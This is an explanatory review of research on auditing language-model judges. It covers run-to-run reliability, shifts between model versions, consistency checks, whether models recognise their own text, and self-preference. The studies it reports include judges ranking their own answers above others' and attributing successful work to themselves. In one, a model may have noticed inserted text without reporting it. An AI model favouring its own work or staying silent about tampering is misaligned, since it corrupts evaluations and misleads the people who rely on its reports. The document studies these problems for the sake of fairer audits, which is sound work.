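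*Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026) shows the gap between correlation and category agreement in real data. Medical students had written 122 summaries of patients' cases, and four models scored each summary five times at temperature zero. The rubric had six parts, some scored 0 or 1 and the others 0, 1 or 2. Three large models had ICCs of at least 0.92, with kappas from 0.59 to 1.00 depending on the model and the prompt. Mistral 7B, a small model that runs on a single graphics card, had ICCs of at least 0.88 but kappas of only 0.32 to 0.52. The ICCs alone would make it look nearly as consistent as the large models.

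Small score changes cannot explain all of this gap. On a scale of 0 to 2, a two-point change counts four times as much in the ICC as a one-point change, while kappa counts them equally. This limits how far the two statistics can diverge, so an ICC of 0.88 for single runs would imply a kappa of at least about 0.52. The published ICCs therefore probably describe the average of the five runs, or total scores across the rubric. Averaging makes any judge look more consistent because random errors partly cancel out. An ICC of 0.88 for the average of five runs corresponds to only about 0.59 for a single run, and in practice a student's summary would usually be scored only once.

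### Four sources of change

Random sampling is the easiest source of variation to isolate, because the auditor can repeat the same prompt. Sunkavalli ran the essay judges at a temperature of 0.7 and then scored some of the essays again at zero. Depending on the model, the temperature setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between runs. It hardly affected how strict the judges were, since average scores moved by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

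Setting the temperature to zero makes verdicts more repeatable but can hide uncertainty. A model that puts 51% on "approve" and 49% on "reject" will approve almost every time at temperature zero, and the auditor will not see how close the decision was. Haldar and Hockenmaier also report that switching off sampling made judges less accurate on the summary task. The evidence is weak, because accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, which is about the size of the normal variation between runs or smaller. Taking the majority verdict from three sampled runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over an average single run.

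Small changes to a prompt can change a model's verdict even when random sampling is turned off. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) ran seven judges at temperature zero with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They used a statistical model to estimate the underlying quality of each item from all four sets of scores, then measured how much the meaning of a score shifted between versions. Each judge exceeded the researchers' 10% limit for acceptable variation on at least one criterion. Judges of images were more sensitive to the changes than judges of text, and on a set of dialogues, more detailed instructions generally made the scores steadier.

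Rewording can also affect comparisons between judges. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring guides for two sets of essays, the ranking of the judges from strictest to most lenient barely changed with the Portuguese guide but changed considerably with the English one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.89 in Portuguese and 0.56 in English.

The order of the options is a third source. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) had two models answer 48 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The models answered each question 50 times, with the options in their original order and in two random orders. The most common answer kept the same content across the orders in only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models underused option D, choosing it about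 15% of the time regardless of which answer was there. If a re-decision test always lists "approve" before "reject", a preference for one position would look like stable judgment, so an auditor should swap the two in half of the runs.

### When the model itself changes

A new version of a model can shift verdicts much further than sampling does. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays:

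| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would produce, and they followed no pattern. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two exams would see its students' average fall by 133 points even if they wrote equally well both times. Averaging repeated runs can't remove this shift, because it affects every run of the new version.

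Correlation with human scores is a poor way to detect such a shift because it ignores constant differences between sets of scores. The 12 judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, although the most lenient judge's average was 219 points above the strictest judge's. Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one cloud service, so part of each change may come from the software that runs the model rather than its weights.

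If a newer version of a model reviews an older version's verdicts, it isn't reviewing its own work, and an auditor who doesn't notice the update may mistake the newer version's stricter standards for self-criticism. The auditor should record the exact version, run all conditions close together, and score a fixed set of cases at the start and at the end. Scoring 20 essays with both versions would usually have revealed four of Sunkavalli's five shifts, but detecting the 19-point change in Opus would have taken about 100. A model can also become unavailable before an audit is complete. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 after collecting its Portuguese scores but before collecting the English ones.

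### Repeating the same error

A model may repeat its decision and be wrong both times. The breathing questions show how often this happens with recent models. In the first round, physicians rated 18 of ChatGPT's 150 answers, 28 of Gemini's and 39 of Grok's as clinically unacceptable, for instance because they missed a warning sign or recommended waiting when the patient needed urgent care. Xiao and colleagues also published the number of unacceptable answers in the second round and the kappa between rounds. These figures imply that about 15 of ChatGPT's 18 questions got an unacceptable answer again, as did about 21 of Gemini's 28 and 28 of Grok's 39, so checking whether the two answers agreed would not have flagged most of the bad advice.

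Ding tested whether agreement between runs is a sign of accuracy. Fifty-three students on a graduate course had models from the GPT-4.1 family answer each of their assigned questions 50 times. In 77% of the GPQA results, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent, but 52% of its majority answers were right, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1.

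In every combination of model, prompt and benchmark that Ding examined, questions with more agreement were more likely to have a correct majority answer, though the correlation never exceeded 0.6. A smaller test on newer models gave mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its highly consistent answers and Claude Opus 4.7 on 36%, even though Opus's answers were more consistent overall. That test used only 48 questions, and a few of the GPQA questions seem to have a wrong or ambiguous answer key, which makes the models look worse than they are.

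A second model may not expose a repeated error, because different models can make the same one. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 got 14 of the same questions wrong and chose the same wrong option for 10 of them, about twice as many as Ding would expect by chance. When judges disagree, their consistency doesn't show which is right. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score how well other models' answers reflected human values. It gave 94% of answers the same score when it judged them again, but its agreement with GPT-4.1 mini, which scored the same answers, had an alpha of only 0.63.

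Repetition can make a biased score look more trustworthy. Nine of Sunkavalli's 12 judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. But on three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge's error was larger than the typical difference between two trained human scorers. Averaging more runs would bring each judge's score closer to that judge's long-run average, which may be far too strict or too lenient. Among the models that scored the medical students' summaries, Claude Sonnet 4 was almost perfectly repeatable, but under the best prompt it matched the experts' scores 71% of the time, compared with 77% for the less repeatable Mistral Large.

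Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, explains why some reliability statistics cannot reveal a judge's errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 180 short science answers and decided whether each one contained each of ten points on a checklist. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdicts, and Haiku got 4.7% of them wrong. KR-20, a standard coefficient that measures how consistently the ten points rank the answers from good to bad, was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have scored about the same as Haiku.

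The coefficient depended mostly on how widely the answers varied in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, changing only that spread moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. KR-20 comes from a single run, so it doesn't measure whether a judge repeats its decisions, but the ICC depends on the spread of the cases in the same way. Zhu criticizes Choi and colleagues for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to judge, since a narrower set of samples would lower the figure for any model.

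Comparing Haiku's decisions with the correct verdicts also showed that it was lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Measuring its consistency across repeated tests would not have revealed this if it was lenient every time.

### Finding errors without an answer key

Even when nobody knows the right verdict, it can be clear that two verdicts cannot both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this idea to test models in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They changed a case in a way that should either leave the verdict the same or move it in a known direction, then checked whether it did. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 predicted that a sports record would get worse and then better again, although a record can never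 get worse. A model making bail decisions granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal history.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone could sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. This guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the forecasts are. Forecasters with more consistent predictions also tended to be more accurate. Consistency across related questions may therefore be a better sign of accuracy than identical answers to the same question, which a fixed habit can produce without any understanding of how the questions are connected.

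These checks put a lower limit on a judge's error rate. If two versions of a case have the same right answer and the model gives them different verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong. A model that contradicts itself on 16% of such pairs is therefore wrong in at least 8% of its verdicts on them. The simplest check of this kind is to have the model decide the same case twice, so the same limit applies to the 400 applications if each has one right verdict.

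A model's true error rate can be far higher than the minimum implied by its inconsistent answers. When Ding reordered the options, the content of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer changed in 65% of the questions. At least one of the three answers to each of those questions must be wrong, so at least 22% of all its answers were wrong. According to the answer key, 50% were wrong in the original order and 71% after reordering. Reordering exposed only about a third of the errors because the model often chose the same wrong answer in every order or a different wrong answer in each.

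A consistency check is valid only if the change it makes should not affect the answer. Reordering the options would be unfair if one of them read "both A and B", and swapping a synonym into a legal case could change what the law requires. Sampling can also produce violations, because a model that contradicts itself on 16% of identical cases will do so on roughly 16% of reworded ones even if the wording has no effect. Ding reduced this problem by comparing the most common answer out of 50 attempts. An auditor with fewer runs can instead subtract the rate of contradiction on identical cases.

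Comparing the model's reviews under the "own" and "other" labels in the full audit provides another consistency check, since who gave a verdict doesn't affect whether it is right. In the invented example, the model upheld 72 of its 400 verdicts under one label and rejected them under the other. It was therefore wrong at least once about each of those 72, and the auditor would know this without an answer key. Sampling noise causes some of these contradictions, and the auditor can estimate how many by running one of the two conditions twice.

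## Whether a model can recognize its own text

Comparing reviews under the "own" and "other" labels only works if the model accepts the labels. If it recognizes its own verdict under the "other" label, it will treat the verdict as its own in both conditions, and the difference between the two sets of reviews will understate the effect of authorship. The audit therefore depends on how often models recognize their own text, and researchers have given very different answers.

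### Ways to measure recognition

In a fresh context, a model can judge whether it wrote a text only from the text itself. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' self-knowledge, calls this "amnesic authorship attribution".

In the easier kind of test, the model sees two texts, one of them its own, and picks the one it wrote. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the harder kind, the model sees one text and answers yes or no, with nothing to compare it with. The harder test is closer to an audit, where the model sees one verdict at a time.

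Accuracy on single-text tests can mislead because some models almost always answer "no" when asked whether they wrote a text. If a tenth of the texts are the model's own, always answering "no" gives 90% accuracy without any recognition. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of the model's own texts that it says it wrote with the share of other texts that it says it didn't write. Always answering "no" then gives 50%, regardless of how many of the texts are the model's own.

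How well a model appears to recognize its own text also depends on the scoring rule. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, showed a small model its own texts and human ones separately. They counted a success whenever "yes" was more probable for the model's own text than for the human one, even if the model would have answered "no" to both. The model scored between 52% and 66%, depending on the source of the texts. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, scored the yes-or-no answers themselves, and the closely related Llama 3.1 8B got only 45% against human text. The two studies also used different texts, but the same model can score above chance on the first measure and at chance on the second.

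Researchers also have to choose where the text appears. In an assistant turn, the format implies that the model wrote it, so the model may answer "yes" without recognizing the writing. With open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, researchers can also look for a signal of authorship in the model's activations, the values it computes while reading, instead of asking whether it wrote the text.

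### The first results and the quality heuristic

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. When GPT-4 saw its own summary paired with another, it picked out its own 73.5% of the time. All three models did worse when judging one summary at a time, and their answers depended more on which model was judging than on the text. GPT-4's average confidence that it was the author stayed below 20% regardless of who wrote the summary, while GPT-3.5's never fell below 76%.

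Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. After 500 examples, both were right more than 90% of the time, and the better a model became at recognizing its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them when asked which of two was better. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. They suggested that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that the correlation alone does not prove it. The two questions might also measure the same thing, if a model asked which text it wrote picks the one it thinks is better.

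Later that year, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found evidence of that. They borrowed the idea of security questions, which a bank might use to check a customer's identity. Ten models wrote questions meant to help them recognize their own answers, and all ten answered the questions without being told what the questions were for. Each model then had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its maker.

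When Davidson and colleagues asked models to identify their own answers, Claude 3 Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude 3 Opus's only 30% of the time. A model that could not tell the two answers apart would have scored about 50%, so GPT-3.5 could tell them apart but usually chose the wrong one. Most models ranked one another's answers in a similar order, and the pattern changed little when they were asked which answer they preferred instead of which they had written, so Claude 3 Opus's 88% may not reflect recognition.

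Later researchers call this the quality heuristic, where the model picks whichever text it rates higher as its own. A model that always does this will score 80% against a rival whose answers it rates below its own four times out of five. If it rates the rival's answers higher four times out of five, it will score 20%. It cannot tell which texts are its own in either case. A strong model tested only against weaker ones will therefore seem to recognize its own text very well.

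### Ten models near chance

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found almost no self-recognition in ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, then judged all 2,000 texts one at a time. When asked to choose the author from a list of the ten models, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. For the longer texts, they named a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, although those models had written only 40% of the texts.

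GPT-4.1 named itself as the author of every text, so it was right about all of its own texts without showing any ability to recognize them. Other models never named themselves. In the reasoning that the researchers could read, the models often linked good writing to GPT, Claude or Gemini, so the quality heuristic now involved specific model families.

The list of names made the task harder for reasons mostly unrelated to recognizing text. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that didn't exist yet, and GLM-4.5 identified itself as Claude half the time when asked who it was. An auditor should ask "Did you write this?" without using product names.

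Bai and colleagues also asked that simpler question. The average accuracy was 82.1% for the shorter texts and 72.3% for the longer ones, below the 90% that a model would get by always answering "no". A model can fall below 90% and still recognize its own text. For example, one that answered "yes" for all its own texts and 15% of the others would get 86.5%. The F1 scores are better evidence of poor recognition, because no model reached 30%, while that hypothetical model would score about 60%. GPT-5 rarely answered "yes", and its reasoning in one case was that it should not claim authorship without being certain. Some of the failures may therefore reflect caution, which can make it hard to tell a weak ability from none.

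### Why the studies disagree

St. Amand and colleagues tested whether up to 21 models could recognize their own text. They presented texts in pairs or singly, in user or assistant turns, and on four subjects: summaries, general conversation, sensitive questions and computer code. Accuracy depended heavily on all of these choices. In pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right about 80% of the time or more on every subject, but most models were close to chance on single texts. Qwen 3.0 80B identified its own summary in about 95% of pairs but ranked only twelfth on single texts.

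Much of the success in pairs came from the quality heuristic. St. Amand and colleagues repeated the test with almost the same wording but asked which text was better. They compared how often a model said "mine" with how often it said "better" using R², the share of the variation in one rate that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. In pairs, R² ranged from 0.61 to 0.89 depending on the subject, so for most subjects the rate of "better" largely predicted the rate of "mine". For single texts, R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.75, but both rates were close to 50% and left little variation to explain, so the lower values don't mean that models rely less on quality there.

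To see what remained, the researchers estimated each model's accuracy against another model of equal strength. They measured strength with ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The table shows some of these estimates for models answering without extended reasoning, though the two user-turn averages also include a few models that reasoned first.

| Model | Pair, user turn | Single text, user turn | Pair, assistant turn | Single text, assistant turn |
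|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% | 79.2% | 54.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.2% | 52.6% | 69.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% | 52.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% | 71.9% | 51.7% |
| Average of all models tested | 59.9% | 54.0% | 59.8% | 51.6% |

Most models stayed above 50%, which St. Amand and colleagues take as evidence that recognition is more than a judgment of quality. But the Arena ratings only equalize quality as people judge it. If a model rates its own style more highly than people do, it will still score above 50% against an equal rival by claiming whichever text it rates higher. A rating for general ability is also a poor measure of how well a model writes summaries, and the researchers did not control for length. When Ackerman and Panickssery cut all texts to the same length, their small Llama model lost most of its ability to tell its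 own writing from that of other AI models, though it could still tell it from human writing.

For an audit, the columns for single texts matter most. At an average of 54%, anonymization would still mostly work, but Claude Opus 4.1's 61.5% is high enough to distort a comparison between labels. Every model in the study dates from 2025 or earlier, and none of the four subjects involved judging a case, so these numbers can't replace a test of the model and verdicts being audited.

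Recognition can also improve quickly with training. St. Amand and colleagues trained three smaller models on modest sets of examples in one format, and the models generally improved in the other formats too. The trained models also chose their own texts as the better ones more often. In a separate test, each model ranked its own answers among those of other models. After training on pairs in a user turn, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions.

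The researchers then trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's texts as its own, and it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher than before. The model thus favored the texts it had learned to claim. The effect was strongest when the training most resembled the ranking task, so part of it may be a habit of picking a familiar style when choosing between texts. Either way, training a model for something else could accidentally increase both recognition and self-preference, so an auditor should repeat the check for every new version.

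### Signals inside the model

A model may process its own text differently from other text even when it says it didn't write it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) used entropy to measure how uncertain models are about the next token as they read. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probabilities spread out. With only two possible tokens, it is 0.50 nats for an 80/20 split and 0.69 for an even one.

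Five models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. The gap between a model's own answers and the others' was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. Placing the text in an assistant turn lowered the entropy further. In one model with published training stages, the effect was absent before the model learned to act as an assistant. It then appeared only in assistant turns, and after further training it also appeared in text elsewhere.

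However, a model can have low entropy on a text without identifying the text as its own. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B reads famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence with very little uncertainty but correctly denies having written them. G. and Lindsey report that a model also seems to use a different internal signal when it says outright that someone else started its answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models may compare such text with what they had intended to write, which they could not do in a fresh context.

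Other researchers train a simple classifier to distinguish a model's own text from human text using the model's activations. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) tests this with four small models and summaries of one or two sentences. It reports an AUROC of at least 98.5% for every model, even when the model was not given the article being summarized. AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen text by the model a higher score than a randomly chosen human one.

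But the classifier may have been detecting machine writing in general, because the other texts were all written by humans. When Zhou and colleagues included texts by other models, the task became much harder. Using Qwen3 8B's activations, they could distinguish its texts from human ones with 99.5% accuracy, but from Llama 3.1 8B's texts with only 66%. Asked directly, Qwen was right less than half the time in both comparisons, so its activations contained information about authorship that its answers didn't reflect.

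A classifier can find such information only because researchers trained it on texts labeled by author. The same activations also encode topic, tone and many other features, and these results don't show that a model uses the authorship features when it reviews a verdict. A high classifier score is a reason to test the anonymization carefully, but it doesn't show that the anonymization has failed.

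### The role a model is playing

In G.'s study, Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 85% to 88% that it had written its own one-sentence summaries, and close to zero that it had written human ones. It gave about the same high probability for summaries by the version of Llama that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. It seems to have been recognizing text it could have written, whether or not it had. The test used only about 30 summaries of each kind.

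The model's answers also changed with the character it was playing, even though the same weights produced all the summaries. As the ordinary assistant, it identified as its own 89% of the summaries it had written as a librarian, but only 5% of those it had written as a pirate. When told to be a pirate, it identified 97% of the summaries it had written as a dragon as its own, but as a dragon it did so for only 30% of the pirate's. If a model gave its original verdicts under instructions to be a strict examiner, it may deny having written them when an auditor drops those instructions.

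Where a text appears in the conversation can matter more than its style. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put identical messages in an assistant turn, a user turn and the system message, which carries the developer's instructions. The model under test did not have to be the author, so the study measures whether a model attributes a text to itself, not whether it can tell that it wrote the text. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the activations distinguished the assistant turn from the other two positions. Seven of those 13 also attributed the message to themselves when asked. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave a 77% probability that it had written a message in an assistant turn, and at most 7% when the same message was elsewhere.

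Li and colleagues then edited this internal signal in six of the seven models. When they gave an assistant message the values of a user message, the models claimed it as their own at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit made the models claim user messages more often, though in some cases only slightly. The edits barely affected answers to simple questions about arithmetic or the content of the message.

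In models like these seven, placing a verdict in an assistant turn does more than attach a verbal label. Twelve of the 25 models showed neither the internal signal nor the ability to answer correctly. With a model like those twelve, an auditor cannot assume that moving a verdict to an assistant turn makes it look self-written, so a small difference between placements might only mean that the manipulation failed.

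### Noticing altered text

A model may also notice that text in its own turn came from someone else. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with everyday choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters. They kept only the questions a model answered the same way in all seven rewordings, then started the model's answer with the beginning of an argument for the other option. After the model finished its answer, they asked it whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

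When the inserted text was reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result, a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of altered texts caught and the share of unaltered texts correctly accepted. Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on unaltered text, so it must have caught about 35% of the alterations. Four of the eight models tested almost never detected an alteration.

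Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference in 48.6% of these cases. In about half of them, it then said that all the text was its own. It may have noticed something and not reported it, or it may have reconsidered the question and reached its usual answer. Across all models, detecting an alteration was almost uncorrelated with resisting it (0.08). A model's denial that anything was wrong is therefore weak evidence that the altered text had no effect.

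The clues varied by model. The three Claude models were far more likely to notice inserted text when another model had rephrased it without changing its argument, but Gemini 3 Flash was not. Rewording can therefore make a text easier to detect as well as harder. Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished its own turns from other models' fairly well in records of coding work, but was near chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Opus also cited as a clue hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added to GPT-5.2's messages, and its answers changed considerably when the tags were removed.

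Some models, notably Gemini models and GPT-5.2, attributed successful coding work to themselves more readily than failed work. This is the quality heuristic again, and it complicates an audit because if a model attributes only good verdicts to itself, the verdicts it "recognizes" will be better than the rest, whoever wrote them. Claude Opus 4.6 had a different bias and attributed almost everything to others, including most of its own successful work.

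Detection depended heavily on the wording and timing of the question. Models detected more alterations when they could reason first or when the question described the tampering in detail, and with the strongest prompting Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the altered reasoning. Warning a model before it answered also raised detection, but it made the model more suspicious of unaltered text and more likely to depart from the inserted argument. Almost no model mentioned the alterations without being asked, so a lack of complaints in the reviews is weak evidence that the text was unaltered.

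### Checking the disguise in an audit

The auditor should ask about authorship only after the model has reviewed the verdicts, because raising the subject earlier could change the reviews. The auditor should put the question to a separate copy of the model, in a fresh context that contains the case, the verdict and its reasons but not the review, because a model that has just rejected a verdict may deny writing it for that reason alone. The copy should be the same version and have the same instructions as the original, and the text should go in the user turn without a label. The auditor can say that half of the verdicts came from this model in other conversations and half from a different model, as St. Amand and colleagues did. The auditor can also reverse the order of the possible answers in half the runs.

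The foreign verdicts show how often the model labels other work as its own. Suppose, in the invented example of 400 applications, the model labels 160 of its own verdicts (40%) and 120 of the 400 foreign ones (30%) as its own. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 40% and the 70% of foreign verdicts it labeled correctly, or 55%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. That is better than chance, but the model may not have recognized anything about the writing.

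A model could get a similar score just by claiming the verdicts it agrees with. In the example, the model's second decision matched 84% of its own first verdicts. If it also matched 72% of the other model's, the model would get a balanced accuracy of 56% by claiming every verdict it agreed with (the average of the 84% it correctly claimed and the 28% it correctly rejected). To rule this out, the auditor can again keep only the cases where both models gave the same verdict. A score that stays above 50% then points to a clue in the wording or quality of the reasons.

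The auditor should then report the effect of the label separately for the verdicts that the model claimed and those it disowned. Here is one way the 400 verdicts from the example could divide:

| Answer to "Did you write this?" | The model's own verdicts | Upheld only under "own" | Upheld only under "other" | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 160 | 12 | 4 | 5 points |
| No | 240 | 48 | 8 | 17 points |
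| All | 400 | 60 | 12 | 12 points |

The label has a much larger effect on the verdicts that the model failed to identify as its own than on those it identified correctly. The model may have recognized the latter despite the "other" label and treated them as its own in both conditions, in which case the overall figure of 12 points is too low. Or it may have attributed the verdicts it found most convincing to itself and would have upheld those under any label. The 120 verdicts that it wrongly identified as its own can help distinguish these explanations. If the label has an equally small effect on them, recognition is not the reason, because the model did not write them.

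Dropping every verdict the model labels as its own would be a mistake, because the remaining verdicts may be weaker or harder cases. Trouche and colleagues faced a similar problem when they excluded volunteers who said they had noticed the switch. Reporting results for the labeled verdicts, the remaining verdicts, and the total lets readers see how much the result depends on hiding who wrote them.

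The auditor can also repeat the label comparison without the reasons. A bare "approve" has no style to recognize, although the model may still guess that a verdict it agrees with is its own. If the label has about the same effect with and without the reasons, the model's ability to recognize its writing probably has little influence on the result. If the effect is much smaller when the reasons are visible, the model may be recognizing its own writing, or the reasons may be persuasive enough that the label matters less. The authorship answers can help the auditor decide between these explanations.

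## Whether a model favors its own work when the author is hidden

Self-preference means rating one's own output higher than its quality warrants when no author is named. A model may favor its own verdict over another model's even if it can't tell who wrote either. In the invented example of 400 applications, self-preference could help explain why the model upheld 80% of its own verdicts but only 72% of the foreign ones when both were labeled "other".

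### Favoritism or better answers

The simplest measure is how often a judge prefers its own answer to a rival's, but its own answer may be better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models answer medical questions and rank all the answers without names. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked Opus first overall. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the competing ones, but the other judges ranked them even lower.

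*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the simple measure can mislead. The study tested four older families of open-weight models and first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families. Qwen seemed strongly biased and Yi not at all, but these results closely tracked the strength of each family's answers, with a correlation of 0.95. When the study compared different judges on the same family's answers, the difference between Qwen and Yi disappeared. Each gave its own family 7.6 percentage points more support than the other judges gave that family.

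A judge may also approve its own mistakes because it approves nearly everything. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) gave four judges medical answers that human experts had marked as wrong, along with the correct diagnoses. HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model, passed all 138 answers for which it returned a valid score. If some of those were its own, its approval would not be evidence that it favors its own work.

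Researchers have two main ways around these problems. They can show the same answer to several judges, or show one judge several wrong answers by different authors.

### The same answer, different judges

Ansari and colleagues used 620 questions that practicing US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, an online medical service. Each of the eight models answered every question once. Each then acted as a judge, receiving all eight answers in random order and ranking them from best to worst. The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares the ranks that one answer received:

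Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the outside judges − rank from the model's own judge

A lower rank is better. If a model's own judge ranks its answer 3rd and the outside judges rank it 4.2 on average, the bias is +1.2.

Every judge ranks the same answers, so the quality of an answer doesn't bias the comparison between a model's ranking and the outside judges' rankings. Ranks also remove differences in strictness, since even a harsh judge has to put some answer first. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, on a scale of 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.2 places higher. Comparing only the scores would have made it look self-critical.

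On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the outside judges did, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 1.26. All eight judges favored their own answers. In the table, the average ranks from each model's own judge are calculated from the published win rates, and the outside judges' ranks are those ranks plus the bias.

| Model | Rank from its own judge | Rank from outside judges | Answer Rank Bias |
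|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

The two GPT models account for more than half of the total, and the average for the other six is 0.77. The measure is less suited to ranking models by bias. Opus's bias looks moderate at +0.97, but the outside judges already ranked its answers 2.0 on average, so its measured bias could not have been much above 1.0.

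The measure also slightly overstates the effect. When an outside judge favors its own answer, it lowers the ranks it gives the other seven. With eight answers, this inflates the average shift by one-seventh, so the shift compared with neutral judges would be about 1.07 places instead of 1.22.

The result did not depend on the scoring criteria. The bias was +1.26 when the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without any criteria, and between +0.53 and +0.62 when they ranked simulated consultations with patients.

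However, Answer Rank Bias measures disagreement with other models, not error. If GPT-5.6 Sol's answer was better than the other seven models judged it to be, it would be right to rank that answer higher. A comparison with doctors' judgments could settle this, but Ansari and colleagues had not completed theirs. Awuni and colleagues had human judgments for some of their pairs of answers, and the family preference was essentially unchanged after accounting for them. This is only a partial check, because the two human raters agreed on just two-thirds of the pairs they labeled.

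### Hidden and visible names

Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking for 200 of the medical questions with the model's name shown on every answer. Hiding the names did not reduce the bias, which was +1.24 places with names hidden and +1.15 with names shown, a decrease of 0.094 (95% interval 0.040 to 0.148).

The small decrease doesn't show that names make judges fairer. The outside judges saw the names too, and a famous name may have led them to rank an answer higher. That would narrow the gap even if the model ranked its own answer the same as before. Claude Opus 5 was the only judge whose decrease was significant on its own, and it had almost no room to rank its answers higher. A model may also fail to connect a product name with itself, as GPT-5 sometimes did in the recognition tests.

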